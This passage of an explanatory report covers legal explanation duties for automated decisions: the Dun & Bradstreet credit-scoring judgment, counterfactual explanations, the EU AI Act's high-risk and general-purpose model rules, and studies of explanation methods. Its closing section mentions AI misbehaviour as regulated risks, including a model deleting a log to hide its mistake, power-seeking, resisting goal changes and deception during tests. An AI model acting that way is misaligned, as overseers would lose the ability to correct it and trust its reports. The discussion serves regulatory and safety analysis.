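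A mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a woman the judgment calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

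In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had not told CK enough for her to understand her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. The ruling became final, but CK received no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the company should disclose.

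The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information to be disclosed to CK. The list included the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. If the formula put ages into bands, for example, CK would have learned where each band began and ended.

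The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this, so the company would have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule from six months before hers to six months after. With only her own score, CK could have confirmed that the disclosed formula produced it, but the company could have constructed a formula to fit that one result. It would be much harder to invent one that also matched many other people's scores.

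CK's case gave good reason to want such a check. The information the company gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw several clear signs that the company's account did not match the facts.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice gave its judgment on 27 February 2025. It first compared the GDPR's official translations, which use words with different senses for "meaningful" in "meaningful information". The Dutch and Portuguese words are closer to "useful", the Romanian word to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words to "important". The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

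The Court then reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. This is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. The Court concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This settled the main legal dispute for decisions under Article 22.

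Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using someone's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. Under paragraph 59, it cannot simply send a complex mathematical formula or describe every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must also let the person understand which of their personal data the controller used. The controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complicated. The CFPB takes a similar position on lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for their decisions.

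In paragraph 62 the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such a statement could be a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the assessment to the Vienna court and did not say that a counterfactual would always be enough or that other forms of explanation would fail.

It was firmer about the two conflicting accounts of CK's credit. If the company had used one profile for the refusal and told her about another, she could obtain the one it had used, and the company would have to explain why the results differed. A controller therefore takes a risk if it explains a simplified or idealised version of its system instead of the version that made the decision.

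Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when access would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. But the company did not automatically have to give CK its trade secrets. According to paragraph 76, a controller that considers some of the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

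### A true account that is hard to check

The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. An explanation that misdescribes the system would breach Article 15, even if the person found it persuasive. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check whether the explanation was accurate, but the Court's answer did not require this. The Court mentioned a separate right to check that the personal data are correct. That right would help someone whose record contains another person's debt, but not someone whose correct record was processed with a different formula from the one disclosed.

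CK could tell something was wrong only because the company's account contradicted the refusal. Most false explanations will be less obvious. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that high card utilisation caused their refusal, when the model relied mainly on their postcode. The applicant does have high utilisation, so nothing in the letter looks wrong.

Data protection authorities are better able than applicants to check an explanation. Article 58 lets them obtain all the information they need for their work, and courts can examine material that the applicant may not see. For a points-based score, an authority could repeat the calculation for several people and compare the results. A large neural network would be harder to check because the authority would need access to the model and staff who know how to test it. Authorities can also test only the explanations they choose to examine.

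The judgment does not mention post-hoc explanations or specify how closely an approximation must match the model. A controller that uses LIME or Shapley values therefore has to judge for itself whether the output describes principles "actually applied". The CFPB was clearer in its 2022 circular, where it told lenders to validate such approximations. Controllers will have to pay for similar validation if European authorities read the judgment strictly, but a good letter template may be enough if the authorities accept any explanation that is understandable and not visibly false.

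Even the strict reading covers only how one person's data was used to reach one result. A company could fully explain CK's score without examining how its model treats different groups, let alone whether the model's behaviour is directed at a goal its developers did not intend. The GDPR also requires fewer explanations than US law, because a European controller owes the individual explanation in Article 15 only to people who ask, while a US lender must give every applicant it refuses either the reasons or instructions for getting them.

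### Calculating a counterfactual

Years before the judgment, Wachter and Mittelstadt worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on counterfactual explanations, which would suit the GDPR whether or not it contained a right to explanation. These explanations also reduced the conflict with trade secrets because they did not disclose the model.

A lender can find a counterfactual by solving this problem:

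Minimise over x′ and maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *x*′ is a hypothetical applicant's data, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the result the applicant wanted. The first term measures how far the hypothetical applicant's score is from that result. The second, *d*, measures how much *x*′ differs from *x*. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the first term gets relative to the second. The program finds the best *x*′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target.

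The applicant in the US scorecard example scored 580 and needed 620. If the lender treats the missed payment as fixed because it is in the past, the applicant has two ways left to gain the 40 points, either reducing utilisation from 70% to 30% or raising income from $40,000 to $60,000.

To decide which change is smaller, the program has to compare percentage points with dollars. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this distance:

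d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum covers every input *k*. MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it, the lender finds the median of an input in its data, measures how far each person's value is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. Dividing by the MAD measures each change relative to how much people usually differ on that input.

Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20 percentage points for utilisation. The table shows what happens with two different figures for income:

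| Change | New score | Distance if the income deviation is $15,000 | Distance if the income deviation is $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 70% to 30% | 620 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Income from $40,000 to $60,000 | 620 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The program recommends a higher income if incomes vary widely and lower utilisation if they are more alike, even though the model and the applicant are the same in both cases. The choice of comparison group under Regulation B has a similar effect on the reasons in a US notice, although both counterfactuals here are true and a lender could report both.

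The result also depends on λ. If the lender looks only at utilisation and sets λ to 0.01, the best solution is 32.5%, which gives a score of 617.5 and another refusal, because the formula penalises the small shortfall less than the extra change needed to remove it. With λ at 1, the solution's score is within about 0.03 points of the pass mark. A careful lender would still run the final figures through the model before putting them in a letter.

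### What a counterfactual leaves out

Under the second version of the scorecard, with its extra 20-point penalty for combining high utilisation with a missed payment, the applicant scored 560. Utilisation of 30% would still give them exactly 620, because the penalty would disappear. Two lenders with different models could therefore send this applicant the same accurate letter. A second counterfactual would differ between the lenders, because the applicant would need an income of $60,000 at one and $70,000 at the other.

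A lender can also choose which counterfactual to report. Suppose its model deducts 40 points for living in a particular district. The lender could truthfully tell a refused applicant that lower credit utilisation would have reversed the decision, without mentioning that a different address would have too. The judgment partly limits this, because the applicant must be able to understand which of their data the lender used. They should therefore learn that their address was an input, but they might not learn that it was decisive.

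Unlike the lender, the applicant cannot check a counterfactual by running the model again. They could pay off their cards and reapply, but this might take months, and by then the lender may have replaced the model or the applicant's income may have changed.

These limits are relevant to the claim that explanation duties do little for audits of objectives. A program that searches for counterfactuals works by querying the model, so a company can buy one and satisfy applicants, and perhaps a court, without learning how its model works. An auditor might use the same search to look for suspicious dependencies, such as the one on the district, but the GDPR's explanation right does not require a company to use it for that purpose.

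### What legal experts made of the tools

State and colleagues tested whether academics and practitioners who work on law and AI would regard existing explanation methods as adequate. They obtained nine valid questionnaires and six follow-up interviews. The participants considered a bank that used a fully automated system to decide on credit applications.

The researchers showed them several types of explanation. Some came from SHAP, a widely used program that estimates Shapley values for a single decision or averages them over many. Others were contrastive, showing a case similar to the applicant's for which the model made a different prediction. The researchers then grouped the answers into themes.

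The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The study also raises the conflict of interest between the bank, which chooses and produces the explanation, and the applicant, who may use it against the bank.

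The researchers selected the nine participants for their expertise, so the group does not represent European lawyers generally, and its opinions do not bind a court. The team also designed the study before the AI Act was final and did not consider national laws. Still, the results suggest that paragraph 62 gives companies less leeway than it first appears to. The Court suggested that information about how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but these experts were dissatisfied with a method that provides similar information. A company that wants to be safe may have to add context and explain the result better.

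Most of that extra work would be on communication. The study's recommendations to developers cover how to present an explanation, what to include and who will read it. They also cover technical risks, and the researchers judged the methods partly by whether they could help verify that a decision was lawful and fair. A company that took these points seriously would need to examine its model as well as rewrite its explanations.

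### Enforcement and the proposed amendments

Authorities have begun to fine companies that do not explain their automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose automated systems had refused credit cards to customers with good credit standing. When those customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them adequate information. A fine of this size gives companies a good reason to prepare explanations in advance, but the case gives little indication of how an authority would treat a detailed explanation that turned out to be false.

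The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. One change would affect the Article 22 exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change, it would let a company treat automation as necessary even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in areas such as credit and employment. Its policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) adds in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company might be able to justify automation simply by designing a service that depends on it.

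Companies that used the wider exception would still be making automated decisions under Article 22, so they would owe more people an explanation as long as the other safeguards stayed in place. The change would make it harder for people to avoid automated decisions, but it might also increase demand for tools that explain them.

The Commission's other relevant proposal would let controllers refuse, or charge for, access requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Controllers can already do this when requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Mondaq reports that they would still have to prove their case, but under a new recital only to a "reasonable level". If someone requested an explanation because they suspected discrimination and were considering a lawsuit, a lender might argue that the request had nothing to do with data protection.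 EDRi warns that the change would weaken an important means of uncovering discrimination.

Member states appear to have resisted the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal, in the first Council draft, of the Commission's changes to the article's structure. Agence Europe reported that a later draft included a recital restating people's right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated processing. In June the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the presidency to national delegations, listed the GDPR simplifications in the current draft, none of which concerned automated decisions.

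The note also discussed a suggestion from some delegations to make access requests easier to refuse. A controller would have needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. The presidency objected that this would affect people's ability to exercise their rights, did not match recent case law and could cause more disputes. It nonetheless put the wording in brackets so that delegations could discuss it.

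The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), this position would let a controller treat an access request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as when someone submits many identical or similar requests solely to harm the controller. A rejected applicant who asks once, even with a lawsuit in mind, seems unlikely to meet that description. The Council would also reduce the information that companies must provide in some low-risk situations, but a fully automated credit refusal is unlikely to be one of them.

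SCL, a British society for technology law, mentions no change to Article 22 in its summary of the Council's position. Together with the earlier drafts, this suggests that the Council has dropped the Commission's broader exception, although a summary could omit a minor amendment. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and they could restore the Commission's wording. Until any amendments take effect, Article 22 and the right of access remain as the Court interpreted them.

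## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Under the GDPR, an organisation owes people explanations because it uses their personal data. Most duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, depend instead on what an AI system is for. A *high-risk system* is one with a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, education or law enforcement, or one covered by Annex I, which deals with AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

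The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops or markets a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells a scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

The provider must write technical documentation for authorities and instructions for deployers, and it must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must explain individual decisions to the people they affect.

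### Documentation for authorities

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to check. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the system to optimise. The provider must also describe the training data, the tests it ran and the unintended outcomes it can foresee.

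The provider of the scorecard in the earlier examples would have to describe how the scoring works, justify the extra 20-point penalty and report how well the scores predict default, but a refused applicant would not receive any of this information.

The requirement to state what a system is designed to optimise is closer to the subject of an alignment audit than anything in the US notice rules or the GDPR's right of access. But the provider can answer from its own plans. Suppose it trains a language model to predict repayment, and the model learns to favour applications written the way solvent people write. The provider could still truthfully state that it designed the model to predict repayment. It would have to report the model's bias towards that writing style only if it could foresee the results, and a provider that had never looked for such a bias might have nothing to report.

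Outside scrutiny is also limited, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. No independent body has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale, although authorities can ask for it later. The EU's 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let smaller companies give the Annex IV information on a simplified form. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), this option now extends to companies with up to 749 employees and an annual turnover of no more than €150 million.

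The amendments also give the European Commission's AI Office more power over certain systems, mainly those developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The Office can order a company to explain a system and provide access to it, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. These powers do not require a company to audit its system before the Office asks.

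### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its capabilities and limitations, and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

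A loan officer might see that an applicant scored 560. The officer might know from the instructions that the pass mark is 620 and that scores are less reliable for people with little borrowing history. The screen might also show how many points the applicant lost on each input. The officer could then reasonably decide whether to rely on the score without knowing how the model calculates it.

It is less clear whether the points on the screen would have to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, described earlier, helped its users make better decisions even though its highlights did not accurately show what the model relied on. Such a system could pass a test of oversight that measured only the quality of officers' decisions, but an authority that took "interpret" to mean understanding how the model produced the output would have to reject it.

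When a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, to give it technical access for testing and validation. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on what information and access it will give.

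These rules could help a company that wanted to study a language model before using it to assess loans. Orgad and colleagues identify limited access to a model's internals as one of the obstacles to interpretability research. But the company can claim only what it needs to comply with the Act, and the Act does not specify that compliance includes searching for unintended objectives.

### Explanations for the person affected

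Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current wording.

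Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. If a bank's system automatically refuses an application for credit, the applicant would therefore use the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when an employee makes the decision with a system's help. Stanciu (2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses credit partly because of an AI-calculated score.

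Suppose the bank replies that its system scored the application 560, below the pass mark of 620, and that an officer then reviewed the file and refused the loan because of high card debt and a missed payment. This reply arguably describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank could write such a reply without knowing how the system weighs its inputs, or even whether card debt affected the score.

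Article 86 does not mention the system's logic, the contribution of each input or what would have changed the outcome. It sets no deadline and no standard of accuracy. It places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may have bought the system and never examined how it works. A court could still hold that a false explanation is not "meaningful", much as the Court of Justice required explanations under the GDPR to describe what the controller had actually done. But the text refers to the main elements of the decision, so where an officer had real discretion, the officer's reasons might make up most of the explanation.

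### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Articles 11, 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those used for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products.

The start date for Article 86 has not changed, because the new dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, on enforcement and remedies. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. Under the original version, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, Article 86 and the duties for Annex III systems would both have started on that day.

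On a literal reading, banks have owed explanations under Article 86 since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and does not need the classification rule.

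The bank has a better argument in Article 111. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed rules start, the Act generally applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every scoring system in use today would predate the rules, so a bank that never significantly redesigned its system might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The amended provisions do not address this conflict, and a court may have to resolve it.

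Even if Article 86 already applies, people may not know they can use it, because the amendments postponed the duty in Article 26 to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Applicants who receive a fully automated refusal can rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

The delay also means that spending on the high-risk rules has so far gone toward preparing for them. No authority has enforced Articles 11, 13 or 14, so nobody has yet seen what kind of explanation companies buy when a regulator rejects their first attempt.

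One amendment already makes it easier to examine models. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to other AI systems and models. A bank could use it to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. However, the new provision explicitly does not require these additional companies to look for bias.

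### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to match existing explanation tools to articles of the Act. They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation algorithms and focused on the algorithms that at least ten of the surveys cited. They considered only *model-agnostic* methods, which can be applied to models with different architectures.

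They scored ten methods. SHAP and LIME produce feature attributions. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one input varies, and ICE draws a separate curve for each person. Decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP imitate the model with rules. Anchors searches for a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same result. CEM and DiCE search for small changes to the inputs that would change the result.

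A legal expert among the researchers then translated the articles into properties that an explanation should have. The table gives their reading in plainer terms:

| Property of the explanation | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only inputs that mattered | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no input that mattered | Required | Required | Required |
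| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required within reason | Required |
| Stays stable when cases are similar | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists manipulated inputs | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Is short | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Is detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Scope | One decision | Both | Whole model |

On this reading, an affected person gets a short explanation of one decision, while the authorities get a complete and detailed account of the model. But the requirements for Article 86 are hard to meet together. If a model uses hundreds of inputs and many have some influence, a short explanation has to leave out some that mattered.

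The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on every property and divided each score by 5. They grouped the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and took a weighted average within each group. A required property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The final score is the unweighted average of the three group scores.

For Article 86, SHAP has 5 for including only inputs that mattered and 5 for leaving none out, so its faithfulness is 1.0. It has 4 for stability and 4 for resisting manipulation, which gives:

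Robustness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8

Its mark for brevity is 3, or 0.6. The final score is:

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

Anchors ranks second with 0.68. It gets full marks for brevity but only 0.33 for robustness, because its search is partly random and can return different rules for the same case. RuleSHAP and two counterfactual methods, CEM and DiCE, tie for third with 0.67 under the same formula.

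SHAP also scores highest for the other articles, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11 and Annex IV. The study excludes Anchors, CEM and DiCE from the documentation ranking because each explains only one case at a time. It suggests that companies keep SHAP analyses in the technical file and show users simpler rules or trees. A company that did this could reuse much of the analysis for the authorities, the loan officer and the applicant.

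That would be a modest spillover. To document the whole model, the company would have to run SHAP on many applications, and it might discover that the model relies heavily on the applicant's district. It would learn which inputs mattered, but not how a neural network combined them or what the network's behaviour was aimed at.

### How much the scores can support

The marks behind these results are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The researchers first asked ChatGPT to propose marks, then reviewed the literature and changed every one, though ChatGPT's proposals may still have influenced the final marks. The marks are also relative, so a 5 means a method did well compared with the other nine. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

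To check the results, they raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings did not change. They did not vary the marks, which can affect the rankings more. If SHAP's two marks for faithfulness under Article 86 were 3 instead of 5, its score would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would come first.

Those marks are open to question because the researchers awarded them for exact Shapley values. Software often has to approximate these values, and the researchers acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful.

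The study considered no mechanistic methods, because they examine the inside of a particular network. If researchers could produce a mechanistic account of a commercial system, it might meet Annex IV's demand for completeness and detail better than an attribution would. The study also excluded models that people can follow directly, including the scorecard, although an authority could answer most of its questions about how the scorecard calculates a score by reading the formula.

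### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often explanation methods contradict each other. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and used the answers to define measures of it. They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four real-world datasets.

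One measure of agreement between two explanations is the share of their most important inputs that they have in common. In the US scorecard example, the refused applicant lost the most points on card utilisation, then missed payments, then income, when compared with applicants who just passed. Compared with all applicants, the order was income, missed payments, utilisation. The two lists share one of their top two inputs, so agreement is 0.5. A stricter measure, which also requires the shared input to have the same rank, gives 0.5 as well, because missed payments came second both times. For the single most important input, agreement is zero.

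The methods often gave conflicting explanations in the experiments. When the researchers showed data scientists such explanations, many chose between them using informal rules, such as picking the method they liked best. FinRegLab found similar conflicts among tools for credit models.

Both rankings of the scorecard's inputs are accurate answers to different questions, so the disagreement does not prove that any one method is wrong. In a follow-up, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that eight common methods can all be understood as simpler approximations of the model around one case. The methods differ in which nearby cases they consider and how they measure error, and none is best for every purpose. A company could reasonably choose SHAP on those grounds, but it would have to say which question it wanted to answer, and Article 86 does not specify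 one.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom is a bigger problem when the company has a stake in which explanation is given. They combine legal and philosophical reasoning with technical examples. If several explanations of a refusal are defensible, a bank that wants to avoid a complaint can choose the least damaging one. Post-hoc explanation methods can also be manipulated to mislead. The paper concludes that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency aims in these situations.

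Sovrano and colleagues' marks do not measure the risk that a company selects a convenient method, because their property of resisting manipulation concerns manipulated inputs. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion applies most strongly to Article 86, because the applicant sees one explanation and cannot query the model. It applies less strongly to the documentation in Article 11, because an authority with access to the system could run other methods and ask why the results differ. An authority without the time or technical staff to do this would be in much the same position as the applicant.

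### Missing standards and guidelines

Companies had expected *harmonised standards*, written by European standards bodies, to translate the high-risk rules into technical terms. A provider that follows one of these standards can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards were late, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the delay as one of the main issues in the negotiations that postponed the rules. Under the amendments, the Commission is to request further standards without undue delay, to help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together.

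Finished standards could settle how much a provider must reveal in its instructions or documentation. They may not help with Article 86, because the new request for standards covers only Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III. A documentation standard could require providers to validate their explanation methods and still leave the explanation an applicant receives without any technical standard.

Commission guidelines leave a similar gap. The transparency guidelines published on 20 July 2026 cover AI-generated content and other matters under Article 50, not explanations of high-risk decisions. On 19 May, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and the final version is due in August 2027. Article 96 does not require guidance on Article 86, though it does require guidance on Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on documentation, instructions and oversight.

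For *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025), Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci interviewed eight experts between December 2024 and March 2025 about what this uncertainty means in practice. The experts worked in Europe and had backgrounds in law, compliance, data and AI research. Several complained that the Act did not define an adequate explanation. They also thought companies lacked people who could use explanation tools properly, and one considered SHAP too technical for most users.

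Some experts expected companies to give explanations that formally satisfied the law but achieved little else. One spoke of "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements". As remedies, the experts suggested sector-specific rules, explanations designed around users, and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision.

The interviews give some support to the claim about compliance spending, but only as a prediction, because the experts described what companies might do and the study did not examine anyone's budget or explanations. The researchers approached 50 people, partly through personal contacts, and only eight took part. Of the proposed remedies, explanations designed around users would mostly improve communication, while a sandbox could let an authority test how a system behaves.

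### BEUC's broader reading

BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, wants the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 86. In its January 2026 paper, BEUC argues that an explanation should disclose the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how it used that data to reach the outcome. It also wants companies to give explanations without waiting for a request, and to promptly give reasons if they refuse a request.

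BEUC's most ambitious proposal links explanations to Article 85, which lets people complain to an authority about breaches of the Act. BEUC argues that people can only use this right if an explanation helps them recognise a breach. The explanation might therefore have to reveal that nobody effectively supervised the system, that its data were biased or that the provider had not properly validated it. BEUC cites the Dun & Bradstreet judgment in support, in which the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation by asking what people needed it for.

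The analogy is reasonable, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and both give people a way to act on the information. But the GDPR refers to the logic involved in a decision, while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the decision's main elements. Only a generous interpretation of that wording would include a report on validation. A deployer would also struggle to supply one unless the provider had already shared its test results.

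If authorities adopted BEUC's reading, however, a bank could no longer satisfy Article 86 with a well-written account of one refusal. It would need evidence of how the whole system performed, and would have reason to demand that evidence before buying the system. The evidence would mainly concern bias, validation and human supervision, because BEUC wants people to be able to detect breaches in those areas. A provider might examine its model much more closely to produce this evidence and still not test for an objective that nobody had thought to name.

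## Duties on developers of the most capable models

Some laws place duties on AI developers based on what their models can do, regardless of how customers use them. Developers must give information about the model as a whole to regulators, to companies that build on it and sometimes to the public. These laws don't require them to explain individual decisions, such as a loan refusal, to the people affected. Of all legal duties, these are probably the most likely to create demand for research into models' goals.

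### Articles 53 and 55

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. Article 53 applies to nearly all providers of these models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, along with other technical details, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

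A provider can do all this from its own records of what data it used and how the model performed in tests, without knowing how the trained network produces its answers.

Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require outside testers, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* refers to "internal or independent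 external testing".

The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. According to the Commission, the code's transparency and copyright chapters help providers show compliance with Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter does the same for Article 55. The Future of Life Institute summarises the transparency chapter as committing signatories to keep their documentation up to date and share the relevant parts with companies that build on the model.

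Providers may comply without signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign and xAI had signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and ask the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. If the Commission does so, any market for the audits these duties require will have few customers, most of them rich companies.

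### Propensities and loss of control

The safety chapter distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its *propensities* (what it tends to do). For example, a model might be able to delete a log file, and tend to do so when the log would reveal its mistake. The chapter lists propensities that could cause systemic risk, including "misalignment with human intent", "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Alignment auditors look for much the same propensities.

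Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and *loss of control*. The Code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names misalignment and deception among the possible causes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list the Code, California's SB 53 and a US Senate bill as recent texts that give developers obligations concerning loss of control.

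For each risk, the developer describes how the harm might happen, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must justify that judgement in detail and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The report must also specify how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse to discuss. An alignment auditor needs this information to judge whether a model's objective is unintended.

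The wording is looser on whether developers must measure propensities. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are features of the model's situation, such as access to tools. Read literally, "and/or" would let a developer test only capabilities. Similarly, developers must define risk levels in terms of capabilities, and those levels "may additionally incorporate model propensities".

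A developer could argue that its model is too weak to escape human control, whatever it tends to do. Once the model is capable enough, this argument fails, and the developer needs evidence that the model would not misuse its abilities or that safeguards would stop it. Even before then, the developer's report must include a high-level description of the model's propensities.

The Code also exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is at least about as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on capability benchmarks and have no "known differences" in its propensities that could foreseeably increase the risk. A developer might meet the second condition only because it never looked for such differences. The Code limits this loophole by requiring a margin for uncertainty and withholding the exemption if the developer has other reasonable grounds to suspect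 a greater risk.

### What the Code requires and what it suggests

The Code mixes firm commitments with lists of examples. The table separates them for the subjects that matter most to an auditor of objectives.

| Subject | Required | Only an example, or left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | State-of-the-art methods that suit the risk, including open-ended testing | Question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations, model organisms |
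| Deception during tests | State-of-the-art techniques to minimise it | Further training, changes to prompts, more computing time |
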